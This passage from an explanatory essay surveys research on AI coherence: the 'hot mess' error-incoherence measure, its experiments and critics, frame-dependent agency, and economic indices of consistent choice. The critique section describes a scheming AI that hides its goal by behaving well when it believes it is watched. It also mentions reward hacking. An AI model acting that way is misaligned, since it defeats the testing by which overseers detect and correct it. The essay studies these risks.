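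Many critics focused less on the rankings than on the conclusion that people should worry less about AI endangering humanity through badly specified goals. A powerful agent can do enormous damage, on purpose or by accident, while wasting much of its ability. A person may be much less coherent than an amoeba but can kill a great many amoebas by pouring bleach down the drain. The US Congress ranked near the bottom for coherence but still passes laws that the whole country has to follow. Sohl-Dickstein allows that an agent's abilities might grow fast enough to make it more effective overall even as its coherence falls.

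Sohl-Dickstein also says it would count against the theory if sufficiently intelligent agents examined their own behaviour and used their intelligence to make themselves more coherent, as people perhaps do when they found an organisation with a mission. It would be a warning sign if researchers saw intelligence and coherence start to rise together in AI, but they would need a better method than a survey to detect this.

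### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

*The Hot Mess of AI*, which Hägele, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses a calculation instead of raters to measure coherence. The researchers give a model the same task many times and check whether it makes the same mistake each time. An AI that pursues the wrong goal should fail consistently, whereas a hot mess should fail differently on each attempt.

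Bias is the distance between the right answer and the model's average answer. Variance is the average squared distance between the model's individual answers and that average. If error is the average squared distance from the right answer, then

Error = Bias² + Variance

and error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

Suppose the right answer is 0, and four models answer as follows.

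| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 or −2 at random | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 or 3 at random | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 or −0.1 at random | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

The first two models are equally wrong on every attempt, but only the first is wrong in the same way each time. The fourth is almost right but still scores 1, because the measure ignores the size of the errors. A model that never makes an error has no score, because the calculation would divide by zero.

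Most of the tasks that people give to language models don't have numerical answers, so Hägele and colleagues adapted the formula. In programming, for example, automated tests check whether the code works. Count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, so that the right answer is always 1. If a model passes a test with probability p, its average answer is p, and

Bias² = (1 − p)²

Variance = p(1 − p)

Error = 1 − p

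Dividing the variance by the error leaves p, so on a single test, error-incoherence is the model's pass rate. A model that passes 27 times out of 30 scores 0.9, and one that passes 3 times out of 30 scores 0.1. The model that passes more often gets the higher incoherence score because the measure describes only failures. For a randomly chosen failure, it is the chance that another attempt at the same test would have passed. This also holds for a set of tests if the variance and the error are each added up over the whole set before dividing.

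### The experiments

Hägele and colleagues did the work in summer 2025, mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. All are reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They were among the leading models then but no longer are.

| Task | What the model does | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
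| GPQA | Answers multiple-choice science questions at graduate level | 30 per question |
| MMLU | Answers multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 30 per question |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes 500 real software problems | 30 per problem |
| Safety questions | Answers questions about, for example, being disconnected | 30 per question |
| Synthetic optimiser | Moves step by step towards the lowest point of a surface | 1 from each of 4,096 starting points |

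For GPQA and MMLU, the model also saw a few example questions before each real one. Hägele and colleagues used ten different sets of examples and made three attempts with each, so the variance includes the effect of changing the examples as well as chance. They also asked the leading models for a probability for every option rather than a single letter, so an uncertain model could divide its probability among the options instead of guessing. In a check with 100 attempts per question, the overall averages stabilized at around 30 attempts, though scores for individual questions were less certain.

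Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions on every task and in every model, which is the clearest result. When Hägele and colleagues sorted the GPQA questions by how long the models reasoned about them, bias and variance both grew with reasoning length, but variance grew faster. In an extreme example, which they picked for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

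The formula did not guarantee this result. Some readers thought it was obvious, reasoning that models make more mistakes on harder tasks and that mistakes are random. But a mistake that a model makes every time counts as bias, even if the model only lacks the knowledge or skill to avoid it. On a single programming test, making the task harder lowers the pass rate and therefore lowers error-incoherence.

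Hard questions could still produce both longer reasoning and more scattered answers without one causing the other. Hägele and colleagues tried to rule this out by splitting the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the half with more reasoning. They found similar results when they split the SWE-bench attempts by number of actions.

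This is a better comparison, but it leaves another explanation open. Suppose a question has one answer that takes a paragraph to justify and three that take two pages. A person or language model that happens to write two pages then has more possible answers. The variation in answers would come from the question, and long reasoning would not have made the model less consistent.

The effect of model size depends on how difficult the questions are. Hägele and colleagues tested several sizes of Qwen3 on MMLU questions, which they grouped by how long one of the larger versions reasoned about them. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on the easiest questions but higher error-incoherence on the hardest. They made fewer errors on both, but on the hardest questions variance shrank more slowly than bias as size increased.

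For example, suppose a small model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 4, and a large model has 2 for each. The total error falls from 12 to 4, and the large model's answers vary less. But error-incoherence rises from 0.33 to 0.5, because variance makes up a larger share of the error. Describing this as "larger models are more incoherent" would be misleading.

Much as in Qwen3, error-incoherence in Google's Gemma 3 models fell on most groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. Meta's Llama 3 models were an exception on MMLU, where error-incoherence did not rise even on the hardest group. For Qwen3, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

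**The synthetic optimiser.** One fear about advanced AI is that training might make a system very good at pursuing goals before giving it the right goal. Hägele and colleagues ran a small experiment to see which comes first. They wrote a program that walks down a four-dimensional bowl towards its lowest point, recorded 20,000 of its routes, and trained models to predict its next step. The models were tiny, with between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Each model then had to walk down the bowl by itself for 2,048 steps, starting each step where the last one had ended, so mistakes could build up.

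Bias and variance both fell as the models got larger, but bias fell much faster. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. The models made no random choices in this experiment, so the variance is between walks from different starting points, which is not quite the same as giving different answers to one question. Every route in the training data led to the same place, so the models had no wrong goal to learn. This limits how much we can infer from the experiment about AI that might learn one.

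Developers can set how much reasoning a model may do. A higher limit improved accuracy, and it slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. This reduction was much smaller than the increase in error-incoherence seen when attempts happened to run long. A higher limit may give a model room to go back and correct mistakes, while an attempt that happens to run long may be one in which the model has got lost.

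Averaging several attempts worked better. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to group size, as expected from theory, and the bias stayed the same. For example, if the squared bias is 1 and the variance is 4, a single answer has an error-incoherence of 0.8. Averaging 4 answers reduces this to 0.5, and averaging 32 reduces it to about 0.11. Averaging is of little use to an agent acting in the world, because actions such as deleting a database can't be averaged across attempts.

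### Why variance might grow

Hägele and colleagues did not test what causes the pattern, but they suggest two reasons. One is that random errors accumulate over a long run unless something corrects them. Accumulation alone can't explain the pattern. Suppose each step adds an independent random error with variance v and a constant error b in one direction. After n steps the variance is nv and the squared bias is n²b². The squared bias grows faster, so error-incoherence would fall as the run got longer. For it to rise, the constant error must be very small, or the model must correct it better than it corrects random errors, or an early random choice must influence many later ones. The last is plausible for a language model, which reads its own earlier words before writing the next.

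Their other reason is that a language model is not naturally an optimiser. Only a tiny fraction of the ways a complex system could behave amount to pursuing one fixed goal, so developers have to work to get that behaviour. Critics replied that the same is true of writing grammatical English, which language models do very well. Sohl-Dickstein accepted the comparison and said that this was his point, since almost every interesting property takes hard work to achieve. That is a reasonable defence, but the argument then has little bearing on AI in particular, because developers are working hard on agents that can finish long projects.

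### The dispute over what the results mean

Hägele and colleagues took their results as some evidence that future AI failures could resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

Hägele and colleagues make an exception for goals that developers do train for, even by mistake. They divide bias into the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what its training rewarded and what its developers wanted. As models improve, the first gap should shrink, along with the variance. If the developers rewarded the wrong thing, the second gap stays and eventually dominates. So even on this view, a very capable AI could consistently pursue a bad goal. The researchers therefore recommend more work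 on badly chosen objectives and on reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing what its developers intended.

The best-known criticism is *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, which a forum writer called RobertM published on 4 February 2026. It objects in part to the statement in the paper's abstract that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". RobertM called this true but selective, because larger models did no worse or did better in most of the experiments. Sohl-Dickstein replied that incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of the three settings and that only one was mixed. The two clear settings were the 2023 survey and the tiny models moving down the bowl, so the mixed one was the only one that measured real language models.

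David Johnston, who defended the paper in the comments, thought that RobertM had also been selective. Sonnet 4 had lower error-incoherence than OpenAI's smaller models on some tasks and higher on others. RobertM edited the essay in response. Johnston thought the best summary was in the researchers' own announcement, where they described the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent. An inconsistent relationship is enough to support the weak form of the hot mess theory, at least if error-incoherence is the right thing to measure, but not the strong form.

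RobertM also objected that the measure has little to do with what people normally mean by incoherence. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is nearly faultless, but its error-incoherence is close to 1. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question scores 0 wherever that answer is wrong. Sohl-Dickstein agreed about the broken model. He said the nearly faultless model's errors would at least be of a better kind, because when it pursued something its developers had not trained it to pursue, that thing would vary between copies and occasions.

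This reply is fair but limited, because the measure does not show that a model is pursuing anything. Suppose a model always gives Sydney as the capital of Australia because it doesn't know the right answer. Its error is pure bias, just as it would be if the model were lying on purpose. The experiments could not distinguish ignorance from a wrong goal. RobertM made the same complaint about the synthetic optimiser, where a small model that stalls halfway down the bowl has a consistent error because it cannot go further.

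Another objection is that good players often randomise on purpose. Anyone who always plays rock in rock, paper, scissors will soon lose to an observant opponent, so the best strategy is to be unpredictable. If researchers treated one move as the right answer, an excellent player would look incoherent. This does not matter for most of the tasks in the paper, because the measure is based on results. A model can write a different program on every attempt and have no error, provided that every program passes the tests. The objection is more serious for tasks without a single right answer, such as negotiating or writing fiction. But the measure could not be used for those tasks as it stands anyway, because it needs a well-defined target, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge.

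The hardest case is an AI that hides its goal. RobertM complained that the paper largely excludes such an AI by assumption. Sohl-Dickstein disagreed, arguing that an AI scheming towards a particular outcome will keep producing that outcome, which is bias. But a good schemer would behave well whenever it thought researchers were watching. They could measure only its unintended mistakes, which might be as scattered as any other agent's. The consistent error would appear later, when nobody was repeating the task 30 times to measure it. An AI could therefore show high error-incoherence in tests and still have a hidden goal. This problem affects almost every test of an AI's goals, but it matters more here because the paper draws conclusions about which dangers are likely.

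In reply to the essay, one of the paper's authors wrote that calling the property "coherence" had caused confusion, and that a more exact name would be something like "cross-sample error-consistency". The author acknowledged that the paper had not studied how few errors a model makes or whether the errors within a single run are related, and agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results implied for superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the accompanying blog post and called parts of it sloppy. The revised versions use the term "error-incoherence" and state that it does not depend on how many errors a model makes or on how consistent its successful attempts are.

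The measure is still relevant under its narrower name, and Johnston gave the best argument for why. Many people who worry about AI expect its abilities to carry over to new situations better than the goals its developers intended. Such an AI would competently pursue the wrong goal, so it should fail in the same way repeatedly. In a well-known example, an agent in a video game learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin. If abilities do not carry over better than goals, a capable AI in an unfamiliar situation is more likely to get confused, and there is no reason to expect its confused actions to be the same on each attempt. Finding mostly scattered errors is therefore some evidence against the more worrying possibility.

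An AI could perhaps be both capable and scattered, by picking a new goal at random each time and pursuing it well. Johnston thinks this would be unstable, because an AI that kept changing goals would have to lose track of what it was doing yesterday, and would then struggle to finish anything that takes more than a day. This resembles the argument from long tasks, but Johnston uses it to defend the paper's relevance. He still considers the paper only extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI. RobertM was not persuaded that it is even that, and expects both bias and variance to fall as models improve, but has no firm view on which will fall faster.

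Sohl-Dickstein and his critics also disagree about which evidence to trust. Sohl-Dickstein points out that measurements on small models have often predicted how larger ones would perform, and he expects such trends to be a better guide to superintelligence than thought experiments. Those predictions were about total error, which has fallen smoothly as models have grown. Small models have not yet been shown to predict how a larger model's error divides into bias and variance, and this division already behaves differently on easy and hard questions.

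### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have published a replication of these experiments on newer models. The closest later work is *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), which covers 11 families of leading models. On many tasks, different models use tools in much the same way when they succeed, and the researchers measured how closely each run followed this common path. When a model always succeeded at a task, its runs varied little. When it always failed, they varied only somewhat more, because the model tended to take the same wrong path. Runs varied most on tasks that the model completed only some of the time.

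On those tasks, failing runs gradually drifted away from the common path, and the researchers found no single early mistake that explained the failures. This assumes that the random differences between runs have no other connection with success. The finding fits the idea that errors build up over a long run, and it shows that agents often fail at things they are able to do. But it does not show whether such failures make up a larger share of all failures as models grow. At least one earlier study of language models found the reverse. Inconsistent errors became much rarer in larger models, while errors that a model repeats every time did not.

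*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides consistency into separate properties: whether an agent gets the same result on each attempt, whether it takes a similar path, and whether it uses similar resources. The first property counts successes as well as failures, unlike error-incoherence. An agent that completes a task 29 times out of 30 is very consistent by that measure, but its error-incoherence is about 0.97.

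## The view that there is no single scale

A third view is that the word "coherence" covers several properties, and that an agent can gain one while losing another. People who argue about whether capability brings coherence usually assume that it is one property. If it is several, asking whether humans or language models are more coherent is like asking whether Canada or Japan is bigger. Canada has more land but Japan has more people, and no further fact settles which is bigger overall.

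### Counting down and counting up

*Counting-down vs. counting-up coherence*, by the AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (writing as tsvibt, 2022), describes two ways of scoring an agent's coherence. Counting down starts with an imaginary agent that wastes nothing and takes off points for every departure from it, such as falling for a money pump, leaving a $20 bill on the pavement, or pushing and pulling a door handle at the same time.

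Counting up starts with a rock, which scores zero, and adds points for whatever an agent can combine towards an end. A farmer who rotates crops, rearranges the irrigation, breaks up the soil and spreads fertiliser is doing four different things that all raise the harvest. A building crew depends even more on combining its work, since foundations without walls, or walls without a roof, are hardly any use as a home. Counting down gives a rock no clear score, because it has no goals and so nothing to waste.

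The two main arguments that capability brings coherence use different scores. In the argument from waste, an agent's score falls as it wastes more, while in the argument from long tasks, it rises with the number of actions that add to one another, such as the thousands needed to build a bridge. A company can build the bridge and still waste half its budget, so evidence for the second argument is not automatically evidence for the first.

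Benson-Tilsen calls both properties coherence because each tends to bring the other. Suppose someone is holding an object heavier at one end. Their hand adjusts its grip to the uneven weight, but because the object looks symmetrical, they push it too far over the edge of a table and it falls. If they had also used the information that guided their grip to place the object, they would have avoided a loss, which matters for counting down. They would also have been able to do something new with that information, which matters for counting up.

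Benson-Tilsen expects this process to continue. A mind that can do extremely difficult things must have some way to gain and combine skills, and it would be a coincidence if this stopped working at exactly the level the mind had reached. Once it has gained enough skills, the mind starts to look like the ideal agent at the top of the other scale.

The weak point is the word "enough". A new skill removes some kinds of waste but makes others possible, and the ideal moves further away as the range of alternatives grows. Benson-Tilsen's discussion of evolution illustrates this. Natural selection is very good at spreading single mutations that help an animal to breed, so few useful ones are left. The giraffe is therefore close to ideal among all the giraffes one mutation away. But it is wasteful compared with all the giraffes an engineer could design, because the nerve to its voice box runs down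 the neck, round the arteries near the heart and back up. Measuring waste therefore requires first choosing which alternatives to compare against.

### Relative and absolute coherence

AI safety researchers have discussed a related distinction between relative and absolute coherence. Relative coherence is how well an agent's parts work together, compared with how well the same parts would work if slightly rearranged. Absolute coherence is how much the agent puts together in total.

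Suppose a firm has 8 employees, one of whom spends the year repeating a colleague's work. Ten years later it has 1,000 employees and loses the work of 600 to duplicated projects and rivalry between teams.

| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 8 | 1,000 |
| Employees whose work goes to waste | 1 | 600 |
| Employees whose work serves the firm's purpose | 7 | 400 |
| Share whose work serves its purpose | 88% | 40% |

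As the firm grew, its relative coherence fell from 88% to 40%, while its absolute coherence rose from the work of 7 people to that of 400. Which figure matters depends on why someone is asking. An owner who wonders whether a reorganisation would help should look at relative coherence, while a competitor should look at absolute coherence.

An agent's parts can work against each other or merely fail to help each other. Two teams that keep reversing each other's changes are an example of the former, and two teams that each have half of a good idea but never meet are an example of the latter. Both problems lower relative coherence, but only working against each other is self-undermining. Sohl-Dickstein's survey question covered both self-undermining and having a single utility function. Someone with twenty unrelated interests who divides their time sensibly would do well at avoiding self-undermining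 but badly at having a single utility function, at least if raters took that to mean one simple goal. This may partly explain why the raters disagreed so much.

In *Representation and Agency* (2026), the philosopher Nicholas Shea also argues that more complex agents have more ways to undo their own work, which would lower their relative coherence. Shea's example is a guest at a buffet who wants to eat a lot but also to keep the respect of friends. Unless the guest weighs the two goals in a fairly stable way, each trip to the buffet will undo the effect of earlier restraint.

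Shea regards substantial incoherence as normal in humans. He treats the mechanisms that limit incoherence as a dimension of agency separate from skill at reaching goals, and thinks engineers will have to design or train AI agents to have these mechanisms. On this account, an agent could get better at reaching each of its goals without getting better at balancing them.

### Whether the observer supplies the goal

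Relative and absolute coherence may differ, but both are supposed to be facts about the agent. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) deny that goal-directedness is such a fact. They mainly argue against the idea that an agent is directed towards a goal to the extent that an observer can predict its behaviour by assuming that it pursues the goal well.

A mouse in a maze that keeps heading for a piece of cheese may want that piece in particular, or any cheese. It may want to eat the cheese, to stop being hungry, or to keep the cheese from another mouse. All of these goals would lead to the same path through the maze, so an observer cannot tell from the path which of them the mouse has.

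Adding a second mouse makes behavior harder to interpret. If one mouse turns away from the cheese, it may have lost the scent or be bluffing. To tell which, an observer has to work out what each mouse expects the other to do, which depends on what the other expects of it, and the calculation soon becomes too large to do.

Rajcic and Søgaard also don't think that looking inside the agent would settle the matter. Two systems can pursue the same goal through completely different mechanisms. A goal can also depend partly on the outside world. For example, a mouse that looks for something yellow may be directed towards cheese even though nothing inside it stands for cheese.

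Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained another program to identify, from a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that measures of goal-directedness capture how well a system fits the observer's model of it, not an objective property of the system.

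The experiment is the weakest part of the case against a single scale. One method failed to extract which task a network had learned, but the information was there. The network's weights determine what it does, so running it on examples of both tasks would probably show which one it had learned.

The mouse's goal is ambiguous, but only to a degree. An observer can replace the cheese with bread, feed the mouse beforehand or take the other mouse away, and each change rules out some of the possible goals, though several may remain. If the mouse never goes near the empty corner, nobody can reasonably say that it is trying to get there.

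*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes tests of this kind on GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI. The model had to cross a grid to a goal square, one step at a time. When the researchers rotated or reflected the grid, or swapped the start and the goal, they found no significant difference in its performance. We would expect this from an agent that was heading for the goal rather than following a preferred route.

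The researchers then trained a program to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The program identified about 70% of the squares correctly, and its best guess for the goal's position was on average less than two steps off. About 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, so the model may have made some of its mistakes because it was heading for the goal using an inaccurate representation of the grid.

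This suggests that the model contains something an observer can be right or wrong about, but the evidence is not strong. Some wrong moves would fit a faulty map by chance. Overall, the model's moves fitted the reconstructed grid less often (82.5%) than the real one (about 87%). When the researchers altered the model's internal activity, its choices changed only if they altered every layer at once, so they could not establish that the model used the map to choose its moves.

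Coherence is less vulnerable than goal-directedness to the argument about the mouse, because it does not depend on naming a particular goal. If the mouse's choices fit both wanting cheese and wanting a full stomach, an observer can call the mouse coherent without deciding between them. But the observer still has to decide which goals to allow. An observer who allows any goal will find every agent coherent, which was Shah's objection to the theorems.

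Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that an observer cannot avoid such decisions. Before measuring a system's agency, someone has to choose:

- where the system ends and its surroundings begin;
- what counts as the system causing its own actions;
- what counts as really pursuing a goal;
- which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

They call these four choices a reference frame. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C either has the goal of setting it to 20°C or has no goal, depending on the third choice.

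Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system. But many legitimate quantities depend on a frame of reference. A passenger on a train can be motionless relative to the seat while moving at 200 km/h relative to the ground. Once someone chooses a frame, the passenger's speed is a matter of fact.

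Simple addition converts a speed in one frame into a speed in another, but nobody has a similar method for agency or coherence. Abel and colleagues do not know which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. Two people who use different frames could therefore agree about everything an agent has done and still disagree about how coherent it is. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful tools if researchers state the assumptions behind them and use the measures only where those assumptions are appropriate.

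### Habits instead of one fixed goal

Looking for one fixed goal may be the wrong approach to both humans and language models. In *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, DragonGod (2023) describes a strongly coherent agent as one whose final goals never change and who always chooses whatever seems likely to serve them best. DragonGod argues that no animal, including humans, is strongly coherent, and that training is unlikely to make large AI models so.

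On this view, values are influences on decisions. They vary with the situation, and experience strengthens the ones that lead to reward. Someone may pay for a friend's dinner and then haggle over pennies at a market. They have a habit for each situation, and there may be no single value of money behind both. As evidence, DragonGod points out, much as Soares did, that selection for passing on genes produced animals that care about many other things, such as play and friendship.

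The grid experiment contains a small example of such a habit. On some grids, the researchers left a key but no door for it to open. GPT-OSS-20B still picked up the key in 17% of its runs, and 75% of its wrong moves on these grids were towards the key. The researchers suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in games. A person who plays a lot of video games might well do the same.

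DragonGod asked critics whether they would take a pill that turned them into maximisers of one simple utility function. Most people would presumably refuse, because they would lose nearly everything they care about. An agent with many values therefore has a reason to resist becoming strongly coherent, even if it would then waste less.

Some of the replies accept most of this. An agent's habits could gradually stop conflicting without merging into one goal, so the agent could become more coherent but never strongly coherent. Other critics think that agents with changeable values may still build machines with fixed ones. For example, a person who would never take the pill might write a program that compares plans and always carries out the highest-scoring one.

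Another reply is that "strong coherence" combines two separate properties, having narrow goals and having little interference between what an agent does in different contexts. A model trained only to predict text has no narrow goal, but what it does in one context hardly interferes with what it does in another. Reinforcement learning may give it narrower goals without reducing the interference, and could even increase the interference. So a model might become more coherent in one sense and less in the other during the same stage of training.

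Like utility functions, habits can explain all behaviour and predict none if a new one can be added for each new situation. The idea is useful only if habits observed in some situations help predict what an agent will do in others. The model's habit with the key is a fair example, because someone who knew about it could predict which way the model would go wrong on a new grid. DragonGod called the whole essay low-confidence speculation. Its account describes how people and current models behave at least as well as a single goal does, but this does not show that more advanced AI has to be the same.

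### Weights, characters, rollouts and systems

A comparison also needs two things to compare, and "the AI" could mean at least four.

| Unit | What it is | Rough human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training sets, which can produce many characters | Perhaps a theatre company |
| Trained character | The assistant that developers train the model to play in every conversation | A personality |
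| Rollout | A single run of the model | One person doing one job |
| Scaffolded system | The model with its tools, its notes and any other models that help it | A person with an office, or a small firm |

A language model's coherence can depend on whether we assess a single rollout, the character, the whole system or the weights. Suppose a user has ten rollouts of the same model rename the files in an archive, a hundred folders each. Five put the date at the start of every file name and five put it at the end. Each rollout is consistent, but the character behaves differently across rollouts, which leaves the archive with two naming formats. The user then adds a note to the scaffold about where to put the date, and the next ten rollouts all follow it. The system has become more coherent, although the weights have not changed.

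Abel and colleagues mention that an agent's boundary could include or exclude its random number generator. This makes a large difference for language models. Given some text, a model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the random pick is part of the agent, the agent behaves differently on each attempt, but if it is part of the surroundings, the agent makes the same calculation every time and only the random pick varies.

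People are easier to separate from their surroundings than language models are, but the boundary is not always clear. Abel and colleagues repeat the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. The stick may count as part of the person or part of the world, depending on what the person is doing. Similarly, someone who never misses a deadline may be relying on a calendar and a patient colleague.

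The choice of units can easily favour one side. Comparing a one-hour rollout with a person's whole life favours the model, because an hour leaves little time for goals or views to change. So does comparing a person who has only a notebook with a scaffold that runs automatic tests and uses a second model to check the work. Comparing one person with a million rollouts for a million different users favours the person.

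Which unit to rate depends on the purpose. Someone who needs a report by Friday should rate the whole system, because they don't care which part keeps the work on track. Someone who worries that many copies of a model could end up pursuing a goal nobody gave them should rate the trained character or the weights. An AI can be coherent in every job without a purpose common to all of them, because each rollout can be coherent even if the character has no overall goal.

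### Whose goals count

Humans and AI agents may also differ in where their goals come from. In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* (2026), Shea argues that both have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, but that AI agents' purposes currently come from outside, while living things have their own. He applies this even to AI systems that start pursuing goals their makers did not intend. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, similarly treats advanced AI systems as artefacts whose ends come from their design. Shea does not think that only living things could ever have purposes of their own. He sees tiny hints that AI could develop them, and thinks people can still choose not to take AI in that direction.

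When goals come from outside, they may come from several people at once. Suppose a travel website's AI agent always finds the cheapest flight and then adds expensive insurance. The insurance undoes the saving if the agent's goal is to save the traveller money, but the agent's behaviour is consistent if its goal is to attract customers with low fares and profit from the extras.

Users can also change their instructions, for example by asking an agent to build a web page on Monday and delete it on Tuesday. A bricklayer who builds a wall and then knocks it down for a paying client is acting coherently, because both jobs serve the bricklayer's own goal of earning a living. If Shea is right, the AI agent has no such goal of its own. It may be following instructions consistently, but whether its work serves any larger goal depends mainly on the user.

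Shea's distinction matters for questions about the moral status of AI, but researchers can still measure coherence. A thermostat's goal comes from outside, yet everything the thermostat does serves that goal. People also spend much of the day on goals set by an employer or teacher. Researchers can give a person and a model the same assignment and see which keeps to it better.

Such a test leaves out what people do when they have no assignment. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, points out that ChatGPT starts acting only when prompted, whereas animals start by themselves. A person's coherence shows partly in how they spend their free time, which most AI agents don't have.

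The test can also mislead when an agent reliably pursues a goal that nobody assigned. The agent would seem to fail repeatedly at following its instructions, and researchers who checked only for that would miss how consistent the failures were with one another. For safety, then, which goal best predicts what the agent will do next matters more than who supplied it.

### Comparisons that survive the vagueness

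A concept can be vague and still allow some clear comparisons. Physical fitness has no exact definition, and a person can be strong but slow. A champion decathlete is still fitter than someone who gets out of breath climbing stairs.

Dung treats agency in this way, dividing it into five dimensions: pursuing goals, acting without being prompted, affecting the world without help, planning ahead, and acting for reasons. One system may be ahead on planning and behind on affecting the world, so there may be no answer to which has more agency. People with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, score high on every dimension except affecting the world. Researchers can still compare two systems on any one dimension.

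The same approach works for coherence. If one agent does at least as well as another on every property, and better on some, it is more coherent no matter how much weight anyone gives each property. Such clear wins become rarer as the list of properties grows. If two agents differed at random on five unrelated properties, one of them would win on all five only 1 time in 16. The real properties are probably related, so clear wins should be more common than that.

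Clear wins should be most common between agents of the same kind that do the same task and differ in one respect, such as two versions of a model in the same scaffold. Humans and language models differ in nearly every respect, so a clear win for either is much less likely. We can still ask which accepts more losing trades, or which is more likely to be working on its assigned goal after a day, as long as both have the same instructions and similar tools. But if humans do better on one of these and models on the other, which is more coherent overall depends on how much weight we give each property.

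## Ways to calculate a degree of coherence

To compare two agents on a property, researchers need a numerical measure of it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, places a thermostat, a chess program and a human on a scale of agency and asks what increases along it. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of agency, but they have formulas for narrower properties, such as how closely an agent's purchases fit one set of preferences, or how well a goal predicts its behaviour.

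For each formula, it is worth asking whether researchers have to assume a goal in advance, whether an agent can score highly by pursuing something trivial, whether an agent that lacks skill is scored as if it lacked purpose, and whether people and language models can take the same test.

### Purchases that conflict

The oldest of these measures is the critical cost efficiency index, which the economist Sydney Afriat proposed in 1973. Calculating it requires only a list of purchases and prices. Suppose someone buys coffee and tea for an office on two days.

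| Day | Price of coffee | Price of tea | Basket | Cost | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | €2 | €1 | 4 coffees, 2 teas | €10 | €8 |
| Tuesday | €1 | €2 | 2 coffees, 4 teas | €10 | €8 |

Each day, the buyer chose that day's basket when they could have bought the other day's for €2 less, so they seem to prefer each basket to the other. If they always prefer more to less, no single set of preferences fits both choices.

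To measure how bad the conflict is, Afriat's method ignores comparisons that are too close. With e as a number between 0 and 1, a buyer who chose basket x counts as preferring it to basket y only if

cost of y ≤ e × cost of x,

with both costs at the prices the buyer faced when choosing x. Lowering e removes comparisons, and the Afriat index is the point at which the last contradiction disappears. At e = 0.9, the €10 basket counts as €9, the rejected one still costs only €8, and the two days still conflict. Once e falls below 0.8, neither comparison counts, so the index is 0.8. A buyer with no contradictions scores 1.

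This buyer could have bought each basket on the other day and paid €16 in total instead of €20. In *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, Echenique (2021) argues against many economists' view that someone who scores 0.8 wastes 20% of their money. In one of his examples, the rejected basket would have cost 80% of the buyer's money on one occasion and 50% on the other. The index is again 0.8, because a contradiction needs both comparisons and removing the weaker one is enough to end it. But that buyer could have saved 35% by swapping the two purchases.

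The index is also a poor measure of how often an agent contradicts itself. Echenique imagines two shoppers who each have two sets of tastes, one that spends 10% of the money on the first good and one that spends 90% on it. The steady shopper uses the same tastes in nine periods out of ten, while the fickle shopper alternates. Both score 0.8, because one bad conflict determines the index no matter how many sensible purchases the shopper makes.

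Economists have alternatives, two of which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes. The Varian index allows a different e for each purchase and takes the highest average that removes every contradiction. The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of the purchases that fit one set of preferences. Applied to Echenique's shoppers, they give:

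| Index | Steady shopper | Fickle shopper |
|---|---|---|
| Afriat | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Varian | 0.96 | 0.9 |
| Houtman–Maks | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The Houtman–Maks index fits most people's idea of how these two differ. However, it gives a conflict over a cent the same weight as a conflict over a month's wages, and finding the largest consistent set in a long list of purchases can take a computer far too long.

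A buyer can contradict themselves and still score 1. Suppose two goods cost €1 each, and someone buys five of each when eight of the first and two of the second would also have cost €10. Later the first good costs €2, and they buy eight and two for €18 although five of each would have cost €15. The first comparison is an exact tie, so the slightest reduction in e removes the contradiction. Murphy and Banerjee (2015), in *A caveat for the application of the critical cost efficiency index*, work out when this can happen. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proves that choosing prices at random avoids the problem if the buyer always spends the whole budget, because exact ties then have zero probability.

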